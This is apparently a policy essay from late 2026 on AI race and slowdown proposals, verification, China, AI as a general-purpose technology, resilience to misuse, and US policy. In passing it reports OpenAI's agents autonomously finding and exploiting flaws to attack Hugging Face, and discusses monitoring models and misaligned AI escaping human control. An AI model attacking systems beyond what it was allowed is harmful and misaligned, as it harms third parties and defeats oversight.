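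Christiano told Patel that the companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. His main aim is to let companies slow down later without a thief overtaking them, rather than to gain time to solve alignment, which he hopes AI will help to solve during an intelligence explosion.

| Proposal | Who would act | What they would do | Who would have to check |
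|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | US government, with other countries | Develop tools for a later slowdown | Undecided, since the tools don't exist yet |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* (July) | US and Chinese governments | Delay superintelligence to 2040 | Each government, on the other |
| Amodei (September) | Companies first, then governments | Limit the pace without halting progress | Evaluators inside the companies |
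| Christiano (November) | Leading AI companies | Pause algorithmic progress until their secrets are safe | Outsiders able to test security and see the research |

Some people want a legal ban on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported that more than 50,000 people had signed a call in 2025 to prohibit it until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe and strong public support for building it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and halt other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

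### Whether anyone could check

The largest training runs are the easiest thing to limit, because they need enormous data centres. Turner wants governments to monitor large-scale computing and license the biggest runs, while letting smaller laboratories and businesses carry on.

Better algorithms would gradually make such a limit ineffective. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows by half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, a training run would need a tenth of the compute to get the same result after two years, and a hundred-thousandth after ten. A limit of 100,000 chips would by then have to fall to one chip. A delay as long as Plan A's therefore has to restrict research as well as hardware, and research is much harder for outsiders to observe.

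Amodei's evaluators could see how fast a company is developing AI. METR's investigation at Anthropic showed that outsiders with access to internal data can estimate this speed, but its range of estimates was too wide to enforce a speed limit. Anthropic was also able to keep the key evidence out of the public report. If a company can do that, evaluators might be convinced that it is complying but unable to convince its competitors, let alone a foreign government.

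One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, which covered missiles that inspectors could count.

Governments can already stop a company from releasing a finished model. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, and both companies complied until it reversed the orders, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. But a company can use an unreleased model for its own research, so blocking releases would not prevent a software intelligence explosion.

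### The cost of stopping alone

In *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, Shivam quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A company or country that slows down may hand the lead to a less careful one.

A leader that slows down alone can gain no more time than the length of its lead. Suppose it is six months ahead and halves its pace while its rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after a year, when the leader has made six months of progress instead of twelve. The leader has then delayed its arrival at AGI by six months and used up its lead. To get Amodei's extra year or two, the United States needs either a lead that long or a rival that also slows down.

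This explains Amodei's exception for China. He would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models from theft and act against unauthorised distillation, so that a slowdown doesn't let China take the lead. He therefore accepts half of the race argument's fourth premise, that denying chips can secure a lead, but rejects the other half, that the leader must also move as fast as it can.

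Christiano worries that a lead offers no protection if someone can steal the model weights. If China took them in the middle of an intelligence explosion, an American company that saw its models going wrong could no longer gain time by stopping. He also doubts that companies are good enough at assessing risk to notice when things start to go wrong. Aschenbrenner wanted the same secrets protected so that the United States could win. Both sides can therefore support better security, though they disagree about whether research should wait for it.

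The weakness of Christiano's plan is that the wait could be long, because in 2025 the companies' security was far from able to keep out a foreign state. A pause of a year or more could use up the lead that the security was meant to protect, unless the other leading companies paused too.

### Who gains from a slowdown

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race. The company is also preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. Limiting every company's rate of improvement tends to preserve their current ranking, which benefits the leader.

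Sam Altman acknowledged the problem when he said that a slowdown must not feel like "regulatory capture" or collusion among the leading companies. Amodei's interest is a good reason to have governments set the limits and to choose evaluators whom the companies can't dismiss. But it doesn't make his warning false, and some signers of the July letter work for companies that are behind.

thezvi, who wants a slowdown, argues that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence to set an example of responsible conduct, that this encourages others to race, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate".

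### China's answer

China reportedly rejected Amodei's call. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, while TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* attributes "Cold War tactic" only to China. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. Amodei's exception made that response likely, because he wants to deny China chips until it cooperates, which he hopes it eventually will. Beijing could see this as a plan to keep China permanently in second place.

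Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how soon superintelligence is likely, but Patel reports that both think the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be needed. A treaty would require each government to believe that the other was holding back for the sake of safety rather than as a way to win. If American leaders keep describing AI as a contest for dominance, Chinese leaders have less reason to believe that safety is the American motive.

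Chip controls therefore lengthen the lead that the United States could use to slow down alone, but they make an agreement with China less likely. Someone who thinks researchers need one more year to make AI safe may prefer to keep the controls and rely on that lead. But no plausible lead is ten years long, so anyone who thinks researchers need that much time, as in Plan A, has to give much more weight to a treaty. Better security does less to discourage an agreement, because it protects American secrets without restricting what China can buy.

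### Whether it is too early

Erdil agrees that the world needs a plan but thinks it is too early to pause. That fits his forecast that an intelligence explosion is unlikely in the next few years. If he is right, a pause now would probably come long before the greatest danger. The subtitle of his conversation with Kokotajlo gives another argument for waiting: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Political support for a pause may not last, and a government that paused in 2027 might not have enough support to pause again in 2032.

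In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, while 45 percent were worried about losing the AI race to other countries, according to Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*. In another poll, reported in Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, about half of adults in six Western countries favoured a pause. But people might change their minds if a pause hurt their jobs or savings.

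Amodei would answer the charge of pausing too early by saying that researchers don't have to wait for more dangerous systems, because present models already offer "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Christiano's reply is stronger, because it depends less on when AGI arrives. He argues that companies have to improve their security before an intelligence explosion, because they can't count on doing so during one that lasts months. Erdil could accept this and still oppose pausing research in the meantime.

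### What AI researchers want

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The result matches Cybernews's October survey of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints. About 44 percent of those 103 people came from Europe, 26 percent from Asia and 21 percent from North America.

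According to Playtech, 39.2 percent said that development of the most advanced systems should slow down, 15.7 percent supported a temporary suspension, and 25.5 percent wanted to keep the current pace. "Stopping" is a strong word for the temporary suspension that the second group supported. The first two groups add up to 54.9 percent, but even if the sample were random, its size would give a margin of error of almost ten points either way, so the true share could be below half.

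Earlier surveys found less agreement. The 2,778 researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey were split over whether progress should speed up or slow down, according to Gizmodo. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 percent supported it. Opinion may have moved towards caution since then, but the questions and samples differ too much to measure any change.

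The Cybernews respondents also had different fears from Kokotajlo's. Only 20.4 percent named misaligned AI as the greatest danger of the next ten years, while 37.9 percent named misuse by people and 28.2 percent named social effects such as economic disruption and concentration of power. Many of those who want a slowdown may therefore want time for laws and institutions to adapt, and someone can want that even if they expect people to stay in control of AI.

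## AI as a general-purpose technology that spreads over decades

Many researchers want AI to slow down so that laws and workplaces have time to adapt. Other experts think this adaptation will take decades no matter how quickly AI labs move. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and they expect countries to benefit by using it widely and well, regardless of who builds the most capable model. They therefore think governments should worry less about who reaches AGI first and more about how schools, hospitals and ordinary firms use AI.

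### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard definition of a general-purpose technology in a 1995 paper, *General purpose technologies*. Such a technology has uses in many sectors of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and makes the sectors that use it better at inventing things. The steam engine, the electric motor and the computer chip all fit this definition. A new cancer drug may be worth more than most inventions, but it does not fit because it treats one disease.

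The last mark explains why the benefits come late. A computer chip was worth little to a bank until someone wrote banking software for it. The chip's maker would have invested more if it had known that banks would write the software, and the banks would have written more if they had known how fast chips would improve. Neither earns the full benefit that its work brings to the other, so Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that both tend to invest too little and too late. That gives a government a reason to encourage adoption even after a technology is on sale.

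### Why factories waited forty years

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand close to the shaft, the whole system turned even when only one machine was in use, and a fault could stop everything. At first, owners who switched to electric power usually replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but the factory worked much as before.

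The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor under a lighter roof, and switch one off without stopping the rest. But an owner whose steam factory still made money had little reason to tear it down. Factories also needed cheap power from the utilities, as well as architects and engineers who knew how to design the new plants.

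By 1919 electric motors supplied just over half of factory power. Productivity in American manufacturing then grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David's statistics link roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of motors. He wrote the paper to explain why computers had raised productivity so little by 1990. American productivity growth picked up a few years later, which supports his explanation. Still, electric motors and computers are only two cases from which to predict how AI will spread.

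### Four stages, each with its own speed

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will decide how AI changes the world, and that the large economic effects will take decades. They offer this as their median outcome and put no probability on it. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

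In his July 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan divided the process into four stages and used software engineering as his example.

| Stage | What happens | In software engineering | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers improve what models can do | Better language models | Slow, costly feedback from the real world |
| Products | Companies turn models into something people can use | Coding agents | Making them reliable enough for the job |
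| Early adoption | Individuals and teams learn what works | From casual "vibe coding" to careful engineering with agents | Habits, training, trust |
| Adaptation | Organisations, professions and laws change | Perhaps software made for each team | Everything that slows institutions |

The stages run at different speeds, so rapid progress in the first is weak evidence of rapid progress in the last. Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades and has hardly begun, even among programmers, who took up AI earlier than most. He speculates that once agents can write huge programs without serious bugs, it will make less sense for billions of people to use the same software, and many companies may write their own. He also thinks AI companies can't work out these changes for everyone else, just as the electric utilities didn't redesign the factories.

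This is why Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, deny that crossing any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Their view doesn't depend on models being poor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told readers who had come to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing that they might not have understood the thesis.

Narayanan and Kapoor have nevertheless changed their position. In 2025 they rejected "fast takeoff" and called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that their framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes the past a poor guide to the future. In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation, STABL, that will measure progress towards self-improvement to give early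 warning. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and still expect human and organisational change to set the pace for society, but now say that coping with advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change".

The exception for self-improvement is large. Kokotajlo gives a software intelligence explosion more than a 50 percent chance within three years, so by his estimate the framework may not apply to most of the futures that matter. By Erdil's estimate, it applies to 80 to 90 percent of them over the same period. Kapoor and colleagues can't use the history of electricity to settle which estimate is right, because electricity couldn't do research to improve itself.

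Some critics think the name "normal technology" is misleading. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over the next few decades to AGI or something very like it, which could replace people in much of what they do. If so, the post argues, "normal" is the wrong word. This is a fair objection to the word, but it doesn't challenge the prediction about speed.

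### How fast AI is spreading

The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026 on one Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the reluctant remain. A common form of the curve is

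share = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *t*₀ is the date when half of all firms have adopted and *k* is the speed. The two Census figures give a *k* of about 0.38 a year. If that speed holds, half of American firms will use AI by late 2029 and nine in ten by 2035. David's figures for electric motors give a *k* of about 0.15, so AI is spreading roughly two to three times as fast as the motor did. The comparison is loose, because one measure counts firms and the other counts horsepower, and the forecast rests on two rounded numbers. Rounding alone could move the halfway date anywhere between early 2029 and early 2031.

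AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the number of American firms using AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualized revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion, more than triple that total. The number of American firms using AI grew by about a fifth over nearly the same months.

Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Under the Census question, a firm that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts as one user, and it still counts as one if it later has AI agents do most of its programming. Revenue reflects that deeper use, along with spending by customers abroad and by people who pay for AI themselves. So a minority of customers is using AI much more heavily, as one would expect during early adoption.

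Revenue is also the measure most likely to count against the slow view. Even if every dollar had come from Americans, $100 billion would be only about a third of one percent of US GDP. But if revenue kept tripling every seven months, it would pass a tenth of GDP in the spring of 2028, and the change would be hard to call slow. Few people expect that pace to last. If it does last through 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor will need to explain how it fits their view.

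The best test of their later stages comes from software, where people have used AI longest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast but didn't speed up deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing that it is ready, a 30 percent rise in releases would imply that coding had been about 36 percent of the work. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent.

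This is fairly good evidence for bottlenecks. But 180 percent is the top of a range, so the typical gap may be smaller, and a release today might contain more than one did before. A 30 percent rise in releases is also large compared with most industries, where output per hour grows by about 2 percent in a normal year. The download result is more interesting. If programmers release more software but people don't install more of it, the bottleneck may be users' attention, which better coding agents don't increase.

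AI has had little visible effect on the economy as a whole so far, which is consistent with how little working time it saves. AI assisted 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. If it cut the time those tasks took by 30 percent, it saved about 1.7 percent of all working time. That is less than one ordinary year of productivity growth, and the gain was spread over several years. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal and found average GDP growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising pay and employment even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable.

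None of this can distinguish a slow technology from a fast one at an early stage. Economists who study investment in new technology describe a "J-curve", in which measured productivity dips before it rises. This happens because firms first spend time and money on retraining and redesign, which the statistics mostly don't count as output. American factories in 1905 would have looked much the same whether the productivity boom was five years away or fifteen.

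### Whether AGI could install itself

The main objection is that AGI, unlike electricity, could do the reorganising. A company that bought computers in the 1980s also needed special software and had to find and pay IT staff and security experts. Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that AGI can do all of this itself. A firm could sign a contract today, and the AI could start connecting to the firm's systems tomorrow and even plan the staff's training.

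The objection is also supported by the fact that offices are already designed for human workers, whereas factories designed for steam didn't suit electric motors. Firms hire new people without redesigning the office, and AI that could do a remote worker's whole job would by definition fit the job as it stands. New firms might skip the old arrangement entirely. David found that industries building new plants were quick to use electric motors, and a start-up staffed mainly by AI would have no old workflow to replace.

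Narayanan replies that people also expected electricity to be a "drop-in replacement" and were disappointed. That is true of the electric motor that replaced the steam engine, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the motor couldn't learn the job. His argument is stronger for delays outside the firm. A hospital with an AI doctor ready to start would still need a regulator's permission, an insurer, access to patients' records and someone to hold responsible when a patient dies. Greater intelligence also doesn't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for three years.

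Present systems don't test the objection, since they lack some of the abilities they would need to serve as ready-made workers. If AI gains those abilities, each side may be partly right. AI could quickly replace workers one for one in unregulated office jobs, and the harm to workers would come early. The much larger gains from work that nobody yet knows how to organise would still take many years.

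Alexander's median estimate for the gap between AI's capability and its use is ten years. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way, so he halves the figure. He thinks a gap of more than ten years would almost certainly be due to regulation, but he expects regulatory barriers to give way. Waymo's self-driving taxis have faced a regulatory delay of only about five years, and some office jobs need no government approval, so AI can be shown to work there first.

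His median date for AGI is 2034. Adding ten years gives 2044, which is only a rough guide because medians don't strictly add. Narayanan said in July 2026 that people will have fundamentally reorganised work "a couple of decades from now", or around 2046, so the supposed opponents' dates are only about two years apart.

Alexander expects superhuman AI well before ordinary firms have finished adopting the earlier kind. He also thinks a superintelligent AI's ability to arrange its own adoption would outweigh everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect people to stay in charge throughout, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. In a passage quoted in the technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger's summary of their essay, they split intelligence into capability and power, and on that basis deny that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous. That distinction is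 useful for as long as AI does only what people allow, but people who fear misaligned AI are worried about the case where it doesn't.

### How adoption makes states powerful

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses the economics of general-purpose technologies to explain international power. He argues that countries rise by spreading such a technology across many industries, even if someone else invented it or is better at making it. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, contrasts this with the older theory that a country rises by being first in a few leading industries and collecting the profits before others catch up.

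Ding supports this with the three industrial revolutions. He attributes Britain's early lead to the spread of iron machinery through many trades, rather than to its cotton mills, as historians often do. Britain managed this because it had many practical mechanics, although France's scientists were more distinguished. In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated the new chemical industry, especially dyes, but the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to become the richest power in the world. Ding argues that it didn't because computers spread more widely through the American economy.

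In his account, the winners all trained ordinary engineers. He calls this "skill infrastructure", which includes the colleges, professional bodies and common standards that let an average firm hire someone who can apply the technology. Changing an economy takes tens of thousands of competent engineers, far more than the few brilliant inventors a country needs to lead an industry.

Three cases can't prove a theory, and the winners had other advantages. The United States had a vast home market and plentiful coal and oil, which would have helped it under either theory. Ding's cases are more persuasive against the older theory, since Germany and Japan had the kind of lead that was supposed to bring power but did not gain that power.

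Ding told The Wire China in an interview about the book that America is better than China at spreading key technologies, and that political leaders are fixating on the wrong things in the AI race. His theory therefore favours the United States in AI, for a reason that has little to do with its laboratories. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* describes his finding that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest. If China's programme to spread AI through its economy works, it could change that.

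AGI would challenge the theory in a way that earlier technologies did not. Skill infrastructure mattered because engineers were scarce and machines could not do their work. If AI can do the work of competent engineers, a country that never trained enough of them could rent AI instead. Ding's advice is therefore best suited to AI that still needs skilled people to work with it, as every system now on sale does.

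### What governments would do

A government that accepted this view would train many people in other fields, such as nurses, accountants and machine operators, to use AI, as well as funding a few elite research centres. It would make sure hospitals and small manufacturers have the electricity, data centres and digital records they need to use AI. It would also use AI in its own offices, because a large early customer gives companies a reason to build products for dull but important work. This helps with the underinvestment that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described.

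It would also support open models. A firm can download one and run it on its own machines, so the firm doesn't have to send confidential records elsewhere, and no supplier can withdraw the model or raise its price.

It would also look for rules that block useful applications for no good reason. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Their main example is medicine. Enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that AI may speed up drug discovery but not the years of trials. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics but think they should go on to ask how to make testing faster without making it less safe, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations.

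They think the race to develop AI and the push to slow it down rest on the same mistake of putting too much weight on what happens in AI labs. AI executives expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and some of the industry's fiercest critics share that assumption when they treat slower AI development as the main way to keep people safe.

### Resilience to misuse

Wide adoption also puts powerful AI in the hands of criminals. The slow spread of technology through firms doesn't reduce this risk, as Kapoor and Narayanan say in a May 2026 reply to Thompson in *AI as Normal Technology*, because an attacker doesn't have to go through an organisation's slow adoption process to do harm. Slow adoption actually helps attackers, since a gang can use a new model the week it comes out, while the hospital it attacks may need a year to approve the software that would have protected it.

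Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of jobs but thinks AI has dangers that even its developers can't foresee, which would justify keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to build resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that limits on who may build or use AI would last. They see no physical bottleneck in AI comparable to the enriched uranium needed for a bomb, which let governments control nuclear weapons to some extent. AI's core techniques are well known, and publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To enforce limits, governments would have to restrict open models and perhaps what researchers publish, then do the same for the next technology. A single cheaper way of training models could make these restrictions ineffective.

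They also cite history. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. By contrast, people responded to the internet's dangers with better browsers, faster software fixes, and "bug bounties", which reward people for reporting security holes. Automated tools that find such holes far faster than any unaided person have been free to download for years, and defenders have benefited from them because they know their own systems best.

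| Threat | Limits on access would | Resilience would |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Keep the most capable models from most users | Use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies, and pay people to report flaws |
| Biological attacks | Restrict models that explain dangerous methods | Screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and have trusted experts look for gaps |

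The measures in the last column are sensible whatever one thinks about AGI, and supporters of either racing or slowing down could back all of them. They also help against attackers who don't use AI.

The case for relying on resilience *instead* of limits is weaker. Encryption is a favorable precedent because it protects people far more than it endangers them. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention a less favorable one, dynamite, whose use by terrorists led the United States to accept much wider government surveillance. An agent that finds flaws, exploits them and moves on to the next victim without a person operating it, as OpenAI's agents did in July, is also more dangerous than a tool that only finds them. Resilience works best against harms that a society can survive and learn from, so it is a poor defense against the first release of an engineered disease that spreads before anyone notices.

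They also go too far in saying there is no bottleneck, since training the largest models still takes many advanced chips. Their position is less absolute than their criticism of "extraordinary" intervention may suggest. They call export controls on chips a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. A delay of a few months is useful if defenders such as hospitals use the time to prepare.

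Resilience is hard to put into practice because it needs laws, budgets and many agencies working together, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for being good at this. A president can restrict a few companies with one order, which they think is a large part of the appeal of restrictions. They want the government to get better at ordinary policymaking instead. That seems right if the country has ten years to prepare, but it is a lot to ask if dangerous models are a year away.

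### Countries without a leading laboratory

Most countries will never build one of the most capable models, so they can do very little with the arguments for racing or for slowing down. Ding's theory is much more useful to them, because a country that can buy or download a model a year behind the best can concentrate on using it.

A country could benefit more from using AI widely than from having the newest model. As a hypothetical example, suppose one country uses the newest model in 20 percent of its work, and another uses a year-old model in 40 percent.

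| Situation | Country with the newest model | Country with wider use |
|---|---|---|
| The newest model raises output by 30% where people use it, the older one by 25% | 6% gain | 10% gain |
| The newest model is AGI and raises output by 300%, the older one by 25% | 60% gain | 10% gain |
| A year later, when both countries have AGI and use it as widely as before | 60% gain | 120% gain |

In the first row, the follower does better because twice as much use matters more than a year of progress. A small country may even achieve wide use more easily than a large one, since it has fewer agencies to persuade.

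The strategy leaves the follower dependent on foreign companies, which may refuse to serve it, and on foreign governments, which may forbid those companies to serve it. When the US government blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in 2026, customers everywhere had to wait. Open models are the obvious safeguard, but someone has to keep publishing them, and a country needs its own chips and engineers to run them. A group of middle-sized countries could share those costs.

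### Where a decisive lead would defeat the argument

The second and third rows of the table show that if AGI arrives suddenly, the country that has it pulls far ahead, and its rival overtakes it only because the rival gets AGI a year later and uses it more widely. The view has to assume that the leader doesn't prevent this, but a state with a decisive lead could. It might withhold the model, disable its rival's computers, or be so strong after a year that the rival's wider use no longer mattered. Ding's historical rivals always had decades to copy one another, and Germany couldn't stop American factories from buying machine tools.

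Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that rivals can match the best models within months fails in the same circumstances. It describes the gap between released models at the present pace of progress. In a software intelligence explosion, a few months could contain years of progress, and the company making it might keep the results to itself. A government that takes that possibility seriously, even if it thinks it unlikely, can't rely on adoption alone.

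The date of AGI matters much less. Someone can expect AGI in 2027 and still hold the general-purpose-technology view, provided they think the feedback from automated research will fade, or that rivals will copy the leader before it can use its advantage. They would then expect the economy to reorganise slowly around AGI until the 2040s. A short timeline does change which measures come first, putting DNA screening and better hospital security ahead of university courses that produce their first graduates in 2031. It also makes controlling AI inside the laboratory more urgent, which adoption policy doesn't address.

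People who hold this view sometimes say they reject the AI race. But Ding's book is about how great powers compete, and a government could easily read it as a guide to winning. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, competition over adoption isn't a race to AGI, because neither side is trying to reach AGI first. It is still a contest, though better in some ways than a race to AGI. The country that comes second still gets more productive factories, and its rival can't destroy the gains with a missile or by stealing a file, because they depend on how millions of people work. But the competition could tempt governments to push AI into courts, police forces and hospitals before it works well enough, because the other side has already done so.

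## Which view the United States and China act on

In its *AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race", the White House defined victory in terms of adoption, not reaching AGI first. The plan's official summary describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards. China's main AI programme also focuses on adoption. Yet many American officials and companies describe the two countries as racing to AGI, and that belief has influenced American policy, especially on chips.

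### Chip controls and the fear of AGI

The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a co-author of a forthcoming paper on the race narrative attributes this policy partly to the belief that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate permanently.

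The evidence about the motives for the first controls is mostly about who worked on them. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer cites a *WIRED* report that traced the 2022 rules to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked for that commission and had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. People with this background probably took AGI seriously before most of Washington did. But their involvement doesn't show which argument persuaded the president, since a government worried only about Chinese missiles and surveillance would also have wanted to withhold the chips.

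Beliefs about AGI explain the later steps better. After ChatGPT came out, the idea spread among American policymakers that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give the first country to have it a decisive lead. By January 2025, according to Axios reporters quoted by Transformer, every move by Biden's senior officials was meant "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The administration issued its worldwide rule on AI computing power that month. The Axios phrase refers to AI in general, however, so the safest conclusion is that fear of AGI strengthened a policy that had other reasons behind it.

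### Winning by selling

Donald Trump's advisers still spoke of a race, but changed its goal from reaching AGI first to spreading American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is everything from chips to models and applications. A July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, set up a national effort to sell it abroad.

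Someone could accept Sacks's definition of victory and still expect AGI in 2028, as long as they thought no country would gain a decisive lead from AGI. Krishnan's claim, by contrast, is about the date, and it was too strong because a year of disappointing models could not have proved that AGI was far off. The progress of 2026 has since led several forecasters to expect it sooner.

The two positions lead to opposite policies on chips. Selling China the chips to build AGI is reckless if AGI would give its owner a decisive lead, but it helps if the aim is to have the world depend on American technology. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have to build its own. The administration later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's newest.

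The administration has still used the race as a reason not to regulate. In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order under which companies would voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models before release. He cancelled the event and told reporters "We’re leading China, we’re leading everybody", adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, Fortune (2026) reported. According to PPC Land, the draft had a 90-day review period, and the version he signed soon afterwards had a 30-day one, after the industry and Sacks objected. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that White House staff had believed Sacks supported the order.

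The 60 days that Trump saved matter a good deal when companies compete for customers but very little in a race to AGI, because a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research.

### The turn of autumn 2026

Pressure to slow down grew in September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Amodei called for companies to pace their progress. On 26 September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Three days later he signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

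Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of any kind, so official use of the name doesn't show that the government now expects machines far more capable than people. An executive order issued the same day, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), required the government to use the new term wherever the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. In a November speech, Trump said that Americans had just invented SI, according to Interfax. If today's chatbots count as superintelligence, American officials have no separate word for the systems that Kokotajlo and Amodei are worried about.

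Each company that signed the accord agreed to four layers of control, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

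Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, so a company can hire a lenient auditor and choose easy tests. It comes closest to the first step of Amodei's plan, outside evaluators, but leaves out the second, a limit on the pace of progress.

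On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House now sees AI partly as a security problem, after mostly treating it as an industry.

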